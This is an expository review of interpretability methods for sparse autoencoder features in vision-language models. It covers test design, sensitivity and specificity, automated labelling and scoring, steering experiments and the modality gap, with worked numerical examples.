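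Which figure matters depends on how the feature is used. Someone steering a feature far above its normal range needs to know what it does at high activations, while someone using it as an alarm needs to know how often it activates for the wrong reason. The post gives the example of a system that shuts a model down whenever its "code error" feature is too active. A low threshold would constantly trigger shutdowns over things that aren't code errors, and a high one would miss some real errors.

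### Building the test

None of these studies fully tested a feature on images, but together they suggest what a full test would need. The following steps could test the claim that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures.

1. **Define the claim.** The researcher decides whether drawings count, and whether one tower in the distance is enough.
2. **Choose a score for the whole image.** A feature has a separate value at each visual token, so the researcher needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the highest.
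3. **Fix the threshold.** The researcher chooses the value above which the feature counts as active, using separate images, and doesn't change it afterwards.
4. **Collect target images without consulting the feature.** They should vary in angle, distance, weather and style. Taking them from the top-activating images would make high sensitivity almost certain.
5. **Add near misses.** Each should match a rival description: another red suspension bridge, San Francisco without the bridge, a different famous landmark.
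6. **Add unrelated images.** A random sample from the collection where the feature will be used shows how often it is active on ordinary pictures.
7. **Vary the written words.** The name of the bridge should appear without the bridge, and the bridge without its name.
8. **Crop and mask the images.** Removing the bridge should remove the activation, while removing the surroundings should not.

The rule in step 2 has a large effect. Suppose a feature wrongly crosses its threshold on one visual token in a thousand. If the tokens were independent, it would do so at least once in 44 percent of images with 576 tokens:

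$$1 - 0.999^{576} \approx 0.44$$

The real figure would differ because neighboring tokens are not independent, but a threshold that works for single tokens may still be far too low for whole images.

Written words need their own step because they can outweigh the rest of a picture. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP classified the photograph as a pizza with 83.7 percent probability. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". Text in a target photograph, such as a caption, street sign or watermark, could therefore activate the bridge feature.

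If a feature is active both on the bridge without text and on its written name alone, it links the bridge's appearance with its name. If it is active only when the name is visible, it is responding to the writing, and the top-activating images probably contained a lot of signs. Activation on the written name alone is an error if the claim in step 1 is about what the bridge looks like, but not if it is about the bridge in general.

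A caption or file name placed before the image in the prompt can also reveal what the image shows and affect the visual tokens, so the researcher should leave such text out.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Knowing where a feature is strongest does not replace step 8. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP vision encoder. They used attribution to estimate how much each patch of the input image contributed to an activation. A feature they named "despair" was strongest on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another feature, for roaring faces, required the eyes and nose as well as an open mouth.

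To check the attributions, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and put patches back in order of importance. The activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution than when they ranked them by the feature's strength at each patch. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. At layer 22, about 14 percent were strongest somewhere other than the content that activated them, while such features were rare before layer 9. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

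The vision encoder can spread information about a bridge across visual tokens, so a researcher who wants to remove the bridge should mask it in the image before the encoder runs. The mask itself may also affect the feature. Masking an area of the same size elsewhere in the image shows how much of the change comes from masking alone.

### A worked example

Take an invented test with 1,000 images, 50 of which show the bridge. At the threshold fixed in advance, the feature is active on 45 of those 50 and on 30 of the other 950. Then

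$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{45}{50} = 90\%, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{45}{45 + 30} = 60\%$$

So the feature finds most of the bridges, but two in five of its activations are on something else.

The names of these measures vary between fields and papers, so it is safer to compare the fractions. In medical statistics, "specificity" usually means the share of non-targets that test negative, which here is 920 of 950, or 96.8 percent. Goh and colleagues use "precision" for what this example calls specificity. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) says that rating a description against a neuron's strongest inputs measures only "recall", apparently because the paper treats the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction.

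Specificity also depends on how common the target is. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $e$ the share of non-targets on which the feature is active and $p$ the share of images that show the target, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + e\,(1 - p)}$$

Suppose the researcher runs the feature on 10,000 images, again with 50 of the bridge. At the same error rate of 30 in 950, it will be active on about 314 of the 9,950 others. Specificity falls to 45 out of 359, or about 12.5 percent, although the feature hasn't changed. A test set with a high proportion of target images can therefore make a feature look much more specific than it will be in ordinary use.

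This calculation assumes that the new images are as hard as the old ones, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose 27 of the 30 false alarms came from 150 near misses and only 3 from 800 unrelated images. If the larger collection also has 150 near misses and otherwise only unrelated images, it should produce far fewer false alarms than the calculation predicts.

| Kind of image | In the test | Active | In the larger collection | Expected to be active |
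|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Near misses | 150 | 27 | 150 | 27 |
| Unrelated | 800 | 3 | 9,800 | about 37 |

Specificity would then be about 41 percent instead of 12.5 percent. Researchers should therefore report the error rate for each kind of image separately, so that others can work out what to expect from their own collections.

Raising the threshold would change both measures. If the feature were then active on only 30 of the 50 bridge images and 2 of the other 950 images, sensitivity would fall to 60 percent and specificity in the original test would rise to 94 percent. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing these results could present the same feature as a sensitive detector or as a highly specific one.

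Fifty targets is also a small sample. With 45 successes, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 79 to 96 percent. The interval covers only chance variation, not the bias that arises if all the photographs show the bridge from the same famous viewpoint.

### Targets that a feature misses

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every language. The critical post proposed searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's strength on every match.

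Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later measured sensitivity for text features in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated the feature, asked it to write ten similar ones and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Among 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages don't explain these failures, because human judges found 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for other real examples.

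A feature can have a clear set of top examples and still stay inactive on much of what it seems to represent. One known cause is that a more specific feature activates instead. A "math" feature may stay inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature and the sparsity penalty favors using one feature over two. Similarly, a "dog" feature could stay inactive on images of poodles if the dictionary had a separate poodle feature. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

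This makes the five missed bridges in the worked example worth looking at. If all five photos were taken at night, another feature may cover the bridge at night, and the label should include "in daylight". If the photos have nothing in common, the feature may be unreliable.

### Faces drawn in text

It is hard to change one detail of a photograph without changing anything else. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) avoided this problem by using drawings made of text. Some were ASCII art, in which typed characters form a picture, and others were SVG files, in which each line of code describes a shape such as a circle. The Claude models in the study received these drawings as ordinary text tokens rather than rendered images, so no vision encoder was involved.

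The researchers found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages and on the eyes of ASCII and SVG faces. They had removed all comments that might name the parts of a drawing. An @ sign by itself did not activate the feature. In ASCII, it was active only when the top two lines of the head were present, and in SVG, only when a circle for the face came before the circles for the eyes.

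When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, even though the full face was still in the input. A causal mask would produce this, since the face now came after the eyes. A similar effect appeared in a person's drawing of a dog, where the code for the nose came before the eyes and no nose feature was active. When the researchers moved the nose code after the eyes, a nose feature became active.

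Reordering also produced mistakes. In another drawing of a dog, the "mouth" feature was normally strongest on one of the mouth's curves. After the researchers moved those curves away from the code for the eyes, the feature was strongest on the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle. The mistake is informative because a red rounded rectangle could well be a mouth in another drawing. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether the collar's shape or its position near the eyes caused the mistake.

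The researchers then steered related features in the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it drew a face similar to an SVG smiley. One of these features normally makes the word "smile" more likely. Lowering it turned the smile into a straight mouth at intermediate strengths and then into a frown, and it also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Raising a "cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

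Tarng and colleagues present these results as preliminary and give examples rather than success rates. Rendering the same SVG files as images and recording the same features would show whether the eye feature also responds to pixels, and whether it still depends on the surrounding face.

Features that promote a word, such as "smile", worked better for steering than features that respond to the corresponding part of a drawing. So a feature that reliably detects smiles may be a poor choice for changing a smile, and even if steering with a "say smile" feature works, that doesn't show the feature detects smiles.

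## Labelling and scoring thousands of features

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on LLaVA-NeXT-8B. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need about eleven years of full-time work to inspect them all, and a careful test takes far longer. Researchers therefore use other models for most of this work. One model is given a feature's top-activating images and writes a label, and other models check the label or measure how similar the images are.

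### From top images to a label

Zhang and colleagues trained their dictionary on layer 25 of the model's 32 layers, using about 779,000 samples from the model's fine-tuning data. They labeled a subset of 5,000 features.

1. They ran 46,684 images through the model and recorded the features at the 576 visual tokens of each image.
2. For each feature, they averaged its strength over the 576 tokens and took the five images with the highest averages.
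3. They blacked out the parts of those images where the feature was not strongly active.
4. They showed the masked images to LLaVA-OneVision-72B, a larger multimodal model, and asked what the visible regions had in common. The model could also answer that it found no pattern.
5. A small language model cut the answer down to a short phrase, such as "Train tracks".

The averaging in step 2 favors images in which the feature covers a large area. Suppose a feature for keys has a strength of 50 on one token of a photograph and zero elsewhere, for an average of about 0.09. A photograph on which the same feature has a strength of 0.2 at every token would rank higher, and the photograph with the keys might never be given to the explaining model.

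To score a label, Zhang and colleagues checked whether it picks out the same place as the feature. They gave the label to a segmentation system, which outlines whatever a phrase describes, and compared the outlined area $B$ with the area $A$ where the feature was active:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This measure, intersection over union, is 1 when the two areas coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. If a feature is active on 40 tokens and the outline covers 60, with 30 in common, the score is 30/70, or about 0.43. The researchers also computed a CLIP score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the label and for the images, multiplied by 100. GPT-4o then judged 600 cases for whether the label fitted the active regions, and two human experts each judged 60.

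| Kind of label | IoU | CLIP score | CLIP score on random images | GPT-4o accepts | Experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 84% | 85% |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 85% | 80% |
| Color | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 92% | 60% |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 89% | 75% |

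The overall IoU on random images was only 0.005. This baseline is easy to beat because most features are barely active on a random image, so they overlap with almost nothing. A harder baseline would use the same five images but give each feature another feature's label.

The main weakness is that the scores come from the same five images LLaVA-OneVision used to write the label, so a label that fits only those five would still score well. The experts were also stricter than GPT-4o, especially about parts and colors, though each expert figure rests on an average of only 20 judgments. A low overlap doesn't always mean a bad label. Zhang and colleagues consider one feature's label, written words or phrases, accurate even though it scored 0.10.

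### Scoring a feature without a label

A feature with clear meaning should be active on images that resemble each other, and a program can measure this before anyone writes a label. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, define a monosemanticity score for each unit, where a unit is either a dictionary feature or a raw neuron:

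$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the weakest activation in the dataset is 0 and the strongest is 1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate image encoder produces for images $n$ and $m$. The score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of images, where a pair counts for more when both images activate the unit strongly.

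Take three invented images with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.2, and the last two 0.3. Then

$$\text{MS} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 0.3}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08} = \frac{0.764}{0.98} \approx 0.78$$

The plain average of the three similarities is 0.47. The weighted score is much higher because it mostly reflects the two images that activate the unit strongly. (The example assumes that the rescaling used a larger dataset. Over these three images alone, it would turn the 0.1 into 0 and the score into 0.9.)

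Weak activations can affect a feature's score when there are many of them. In the earlier example, a feature had ten strong activations on the Golden Gate Bridge and 90 activations on other things, each a tenth as strong. If pairs of bridge images have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the feature's score is only 0.23. A labeling model given the top five images would receive only images of the bridge.

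Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment. They showed people the 16 top-activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. With three answers for each of 1,000 pairs, the majority agreed with the score 82.8 percent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 percent when they differed by 0.8 or more. This supports the score as a measure of how alike the top images look. The study did not show people weakly activating images or ask them what a unit represents.

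### Dictionary units and raw neurons

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare dictionary units with raw neurons in CLIP's vision encoder. The best raw neuron scored 0.01 at every layer they tried, while the best dictionary unit scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Having more units can't fully explain this gap, because about 90 percent of the dictionary's units still outscored the raw neurons when it had the same number of units as the layer had neurons.

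The size of the gap depends heavily on the encoder used to measure similarity. With DINOv2, Pach and colleagues found an average score of 0.0135 for raw neurons in CLIP's last layer and 0.23, 17 times higher, for the units of one of their better dictionaries. With a smaller CLIP model, the averages were 0.48 and 0.62. The ranking of units is more reliable than the scores themselves, because both encoders usually gave the same unit in a pair the higher score, and their scores predicted people's choices about equally well.

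Any encoder used for scoring may also score abstract features too low. CLIP's Rio de Janeiro feature, for example, responds to both a flag and a sidewalk pattern, which look nothing alike. An encoder that relies mostly on appearance could give this feature a low score even though it represents a single concept.

The rescaling probably also exaggerates the gap. A dictionary unit is zero on most images, so most pairs get no weight. A raw neuron takes positive and negative values, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 puts an ordinary image somewhere in between. Suppose ten dog photographs have an activation of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and 990 other photographs have a similarity of 0.01 to everything. A unit with an activation of 0 on those 990 scores 0.9, while a unit with a rescaled activation of 0.5 on them scores 0.01, even though both have the same top images. The second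 score is little more than the average similarity of any two photographs, which would explain why the raw neurons' scores were nearly identical.

Pach and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the individual numbers in CLIP's residual stream or final output, not the neurons inside feed-forward steps that Cammarata and others argue are readable. In *Line of Sight*, human raters looked at activating examples from LLaVA-NeXT and found both dictionary features and neurons highly interpretable, with the features only slightly more so. I trust the claim that dictionaries separate images more cleanly than CLIP's raw numbers do, but not the factor of 17.

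### Similar images don't guarantee a useful label

A useful label should let someone predict how a feature behaves on new images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for dictionaries trained on three vision encoders. LLaVA-1.5 described each cell of a four-by-four grid laid over a feature's ten top-activating images. A language model read the descriptions and activations for five of the images and wrote a label. It then used the label to predict the feature's activation in each cell of the other five images and five random ones, working from their descriptions. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

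Average label scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 dictionaries, where 1 is perfect prediction. Shuffling the descriptions in one setup lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the cells contain. Label scores did not track monosemanticity scores. The dictionary with the highest average monosemanticity (0.106) had a label score of 0.16, while the one with the highest label score (0.43) had a monosemanticity of 0.001.

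These figures are averages over whole dictionaries, so within a single dictionary the features with the most similar images might be the easiest to label. A low label score can also come from a poor description of the image, since the language model never sees the image itself. Many labels used generic terms, which makes exact predictions harder. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the automated scores with those of 16 people on two features and found a correlation of 0.62. With only 14 images, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

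### Labels from images and labels from text

A feature of a multimodal language model can be active on visual tokens, text tokens or both, so it can have two labels. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (June 2026), Lanza, Lee and Wermter looked for both labels for the first 5,000 features of the same type of LLaVA-NeXT dictionary that Zhang and colleagues used. For each feature, they selected the five samples with the highest average activation over visual tokens and the five with the highest over text tokens. They marked the words in the text that activated the feature, and a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model then wrote one label from the masked images and another from the marked text.

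Only 249 features received both labels. Lanza and colleagues converted each label into one vector with CLIP and another with ALIGN, a similar pair of networks. They counted two labels as agreeing if the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold for both the CLIP vectors and the ALIGN vectors.

| Threshold | Features whose two labels agree | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 53% |
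| 0.9 | 23 | 9% |

A threshold of 0.8 gave 132 multimodal features, including one for kayaking and one for breakfast food. Another 2,291 features were counted as textual and 470 as visual. The number of multimodal features depends on the threshold, and it would help to know how often labels from two unrelated features pass it.

The two labels aren't independent either. The model had the images, the question and the answer as input when it wrote each label. Its instructions were to concentrate on either the images or the text, but a picture of a kayak could easily push an ambiguous text label toward kayaking. Labeling each kind of input with the other hidden would give a cleaner measure of agreement.

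Lanza and colleagues included the extra text because it seemed to improve the visual labels. When CLIP compared a feature's images with all the labels, it ranked the right one first 45 percent of the time, up from 15 percent with the method of Zhang and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from CLIP having fewer labels to choose from, since the new method kept about 600 visual and multimodal labels, compared with 1,391 for the old one. The test also reused the images from which the labels were generated. The two methods scored almost the same on a coarser measure, which compared images with categories such as "object" or "texture".

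### Naming the bird instead of the branch

Many of the top images for a feature that responds to branches will also contain birds, so an explaining model may well name the bird instead of the branches. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found many such errors in dictionaries for the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. One feature was labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" based on its top images, although it seemed to respond to the branches.

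They found this by labelling features a second way. They gave the model a blank white image, added one feature's direction at every position inside the vision encoder, and asked the language model what the image showed. The input contained no bird that could influence the answer, and for this feature the model described a dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches.

Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in IoU. When they used heatmaps, which highlight the active regions but leave the rest of the picture visible, the top-image method named an animal for 125 features that steering had labeled as background. When they blacked out the inactive regions instead, this happened for only 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. These counts don't give the error rate for a typical feature, because the 300 were chosen for how much the methods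 disagreed on them.

Lanza and colleagues argue, however, that masking removes context the explaining model needs. When Ferrando and colleagues tested labels for Gemma 3 on new images, the heatmap labels did better than the masked ones. A feature that requires several things at once, such as the pills and the frowning face in the "despair" example, could also be hard to recognize from its active patches alone.

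Position is even easier to miss. None of the six categories that Zhang and colleagues used fits a feature like "upper left of the picture", and their prompt asks for common patterns, objects or concepts in the highlighted regions. Given five images with different things in the same corner, the explaining model might find no pattern, or name an object that happens to appear in several of them. Kitano and colleagues found position-selective axes by recording coordinates, which doesn't require an explaining model.

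### Whether labeled features change the output

Zhang and colleagues tested some of their labels by steering, setting a feature to a high value at every token. Raising a feature for people eating turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about greed. Raising a feature labeled from pictures of chairs produced a story about a chairman, which suggests the feature is tied to the word "chair" as well as the furniture.

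In a broader test, the researchers steered 100 object features while the model described a white image, and only 11 changed its answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of selected steered answers at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 2.02 for a random selection. Zhang and colleagues note that the effect depends heavily on the prompt, so some of the other 89 features might work in a different setting. But a label that fits a feature's images is evidently a poor guide to whether steering that feature will change the model's answer.

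They also tried to correct errors. LLaVA-NeXT wrongly answered yes to a question about Bolivia on a map, but stopped doing so when they raised a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs. They expected features for written words to make the model attend more to the text in the picture. In the study's supplement, raising a single feature improved 9 of 100 answers, worsened 2 and left 89 unchanged. With so few changes, chance could explain much of the difference.

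Pach and colleagues got stronger effects by changing the vision encoder instead. They trained a dictionary on visual tokens from layer 22 of CLIP and inserted it between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving the language model unchanged. They then gave the model a blank image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the activation of a "pencil" unit, the poem mentioned pencils more and more.

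They repeated this with 100 units and ten requests, such as inventing a new holiday, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the results. For comparison, they steered with the difference between average activations, the kind of direction that turned chickens into pizzas in *Line of Sight*.

| Outcome | Dictionary unit | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Concept added | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Concept added and request still followed | 42.4% | 35.8% |
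| Concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Concept removed and unrelated content kept | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The dictionary units were no better at adding or removing a concept, but they did less damage to the rest of the answer. The effect of steering a unit didn't always match its exact meaning. Steering a unit for golden retrievers could produce any dog-related output, perhaps because LLaVA doesn't distinguish dog breeds well. Some units detected their concept but had no clear effect when steered.

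Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) examined the same problem with text features. Two features had top examples about the color green, and both were active when the model answered a question about the color of grass. Lowering the first changed the answer from green to red, while lowering the second had no effect. The second feature did matter when the model was asked for green's hexadecimal color code.

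The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to steer the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given only each feature's top examples. When it was also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, its score improved to 0.355. These results are preliminary and come from text, but they suggest that top examples reveal very little about which of several similar features controls an answer.

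### Testing labels on new images

Some of these faults are fairly easy to fix. Scoring a label on different images from those used to write it prevents the label from passing just because it fits five particular photographs. Ferrando and colleagues did this and also had an image generator draw new pictures from each label. They measured how often a generated picture activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph did, with 0.5 as the chance level.

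| How the label was made, Gemma 3 | IoU | Generated picture beats random photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 |
| Top images, masked, with steering | 0.216 | 0.788 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 |
| Top images, heatmaps, with steering | 0.203 | 0.838 |

The methods have similar IoU scores but differ more in the test with generated pictures. Steering the feature while the model processes the top images improved the labels for both kinds of highlighting, as it did in InternVL3. Labels from top images were better on average when they resembled the labels from steering alone, so agreement between the two methods could help researchers decide which labels to trust.

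Combining the methods barely reduced the confusion between animals and backgrounds. With heatmaps, the number of background features labeled as animals in Gemma 3 fell only from 125 to 116. The generated pictures may not expose this error either. A generator prompted for a bird on a branch will draw the branch, so a branch feature will respond and its wrong label will pass the test.

Researchers could catch a mistaken label by generating near misses, such as birds in flight and branches without birds, and seeing which set activates the feature. Ferrando and colleagues compared their generated pictures only with random photographs, so their results don't show how much near misses would help. The closest evidence is that masking, which would remove the bird in this example, eliminated most of the mistaken animal labels. To account for weak activations, researchers could also show the explaining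 model images from several levels of activation, as Goh and colleagues did with their human labeler, instead of only the top five.

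## Whether images and text share features

Some dictionary features respond to a concept in both text and pictures, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. But when Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on images and captions together in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, almost all the heavily used features were active only on images or only on captions. The Claude result suggests that a model has one representation of a bridge for both text and images, while the later result suggests that it has a separate one for each.

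One study examined Claude, a generative model that writes text. Papadimitriou and colleagues mostly studied paired encoders such as CLIP, which only turn a whole image or caption into one vector. A split between image and text features in CLIP's output doesn't show how LLaVA's language model represents a picture twenty layers later. In both kinds of model, a dictionary can also split a concept into separate features even though the model represents it only once.

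### The modality gap

Images and texts tend to occupy separate regions of activation space, even when they are about the same thing. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, a modality being a kind of input. (Some papers use the term differently. In *TokenSwap* (2026), it means the accuracy a model loses when pictures replace some of the words in a question.)

In paired encoders, the gap between image and text vectors is mostly a difference in direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that two images or two captions were, on average, much closer to each other than an image was to a caption. The vectors for each modality lie in their own narrow cone. The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector, $\Delta = \mu_I - \mu_T$.

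In generative models, image and text vectors also differ greatly in length. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured both as they enter the language model.

| Model | Average length, visual tokens | Average length, text tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 6 |

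The difference affects later layers because of where these models rescale their vectors. Each layer works on a rescaled copy, but adds its output to the original. Li and colleagues assume that the output is therefore about equally long for every token. If it has length $C$ and makes an angle $\phi$ with a vector $h$, it turns that vector by an angle $\theta$ given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

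Adding an output of length 1 at a right angle to $h$ turns a LLaVA-1.5 text token of length 1.08 by 43 degrees, but a visual token of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. In the real models, visual tokens did change direction more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens, and the difference was smaller in models with a smaller ratio of visual to text token length.

Li and colleagues added a rescaling step after LLaVA-1.5's connector to match the lengths of the image and text vectors. The model improved on both image tests and text-only tests, so the mismatch in length is evidently not necessary for its performance.

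*Process then Retrieve* (2026) proposes that visual tokens arrive with most of their meaning already worked out, which would be another reason models treat them differently from text tokens. When the researchers replaced visual tokens with the closest text tokens, the model attended more to those positions at every depth. They argue that the swap preserved the meaning, so the model must have been responding to the kind of token. Preserved meaning is a strong assumption, since Krojer and colleagues found that the closest input embedding matched a relevant word for only about a third of visual tokens. The swap would usually change the vector's length as well.

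### How a gap can split one concept into two features

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers. The first is 3 for images and −3 for text. The second is 2 if the input is about a dog and 0 otherwise. This model represents dogs in exactly the same way in both modalities.

Suppose a dictionary learns a slightly tilted dog direction, (0.2, 0.98), and the feature counts as active when the dot product exceeds 2.

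| Input | Activation | Dot product | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (3, 2) | 2.56 | yes |
| Text about a dog | (−3, 2) | 1.36 | no |
| Other photograph | (3, 0) | 0.60 | no |
| Other text | (−3, 0) | −0.60 | no |

A dog raises the dot product by 1.96 in both modalities, but the feature looks like a detector for pictures of dogs because the tilt and the threshold keep it inactive on text. Only those two things keep it inactive there. Subtracting each modality's average for non-dog inputs would make the dot product 1.96 for both dog inputs and zero for the rest, so with any threshold below 1.96 the feature would activate on both dog inputs.

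Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the projection effect. It can also occur in dictionaries that keep only the strongest features for each input, because a small, consistent advantage for one modality can determine which features are kept.

Differences in length can have a similar effect. If a visual token of length 40 and a text token of length 1.08 both have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the dog direction, their dot products with it are 12 and 0.32. With any fixed threshold between those values, "dog" counts as an image feature. This can't explain the split that Papadimitriou and colleagues found, since they scaled every vector to the same length, but it could happen in LLaVA.

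### Scoring a feature by modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues measured the split with a modality score, the share of a feature's activation that comes from images:

$$m_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the two terms are its averages over image inputs and text inputs. A feature scores 1 if it is active only on images, 0 if it is active only on text, and 0.5 if it is equally active on both.

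The averages matter because the numbers of image and text inputs are rarely equal. For example, a LLaVA-1.5 prompt might have 576 visual tokens and 64 text tokens, with a feature that has strength 1 on one in eight tokens of each kind. Its total activation is 72 on visual tokens and 8 on text tokens. Dividing the visual total by the combined total gives 72/80, or 0.9, which makes it look like an image feature. Doing the same with averages gives 0.125/0.25, or 0.5.

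Averaging still leaves a problem when a concept takes up different shares of the image and text tokens. A dog may cover a quarter of a picture's tokens, while the text mentions it once in 64 tokens. A feature that detected dogs perfectly in both, always with strength 1, would then score 0.94. Using the highest activation in each image and each text would avoid this. Paired encoders don't have the problem, since they produce one vector per image and one per caption.

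Averaging also can't correct for an imbalance in the dictionary's training data. When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5, the more common modality gained more features specific to it.

In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about CLIP, that most of its features are cross-modal. Part of the disagreement comes from how they defined "cross-modal." They scored each feature by computing its image share for each image-caption pair and averaging over pairs, then called it cross-modal if its score was within one standard deviation of the mean over all features. Under that rule, four features with scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.98 have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The middle two count as cross-modal, even though each gets 90 percent of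 its activation from one modality. Because the rule classifies features relative to each other, it can't show how many are shared.

A score near 0.5 doesn't show that a feature means the same thing in images and text. A feature that is active on pictures of sky and on captions about weddings could score exactly 0.5.

### Paired encoders

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 600,000 vectors from COCO images and captions, for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In all four models, most features had scores close to 0 or 1, and the pattern was stronger when they weighted features by average activation. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain this pattern. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99 percent of all activation. These features were very similar across five training runs (0.92, where 1 is a perfect match), although the full dictionaries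 matched poorly (0.16).

They then tested how well each feature's direction alone separated images from text, by taking its dot product with every vector and using the result as a classifier. If single-modality features simply encoded "this is an image", all of them should have separated the two well. Many did, especially the most heavily used ones. But a substantial number, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, were close to chance, as the tilted dog direction would be with a smaller tilt. For those features, the split seems to come largely from the sparsity step.

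To find features that correspond across the gap, the researchers computed a bridge score for each pair:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The score's first factor is large when feature $i$ is active on an image and feature $j$ on its caption, and its second is large when their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ are similar. The score linked one image feature for surfboards to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. It favors features that are active very often, because the first factor isn't corrected for frequency. Still, it shows that a dictionary with few shared features can contain many related image and text features.

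A different kind of autoencoder finds more sharing in the same models. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the usual encoder, which scores all features at once, with a method called matching pursuit:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder, $r = x$.
2. Find the feature direction $d_j$ with the largest dot product with $r$.
3. Record that dot product as the feature's strength and subtract its contribution, so that $r$ becomes $r - (r \cdot d_j)\,d_j$.
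4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

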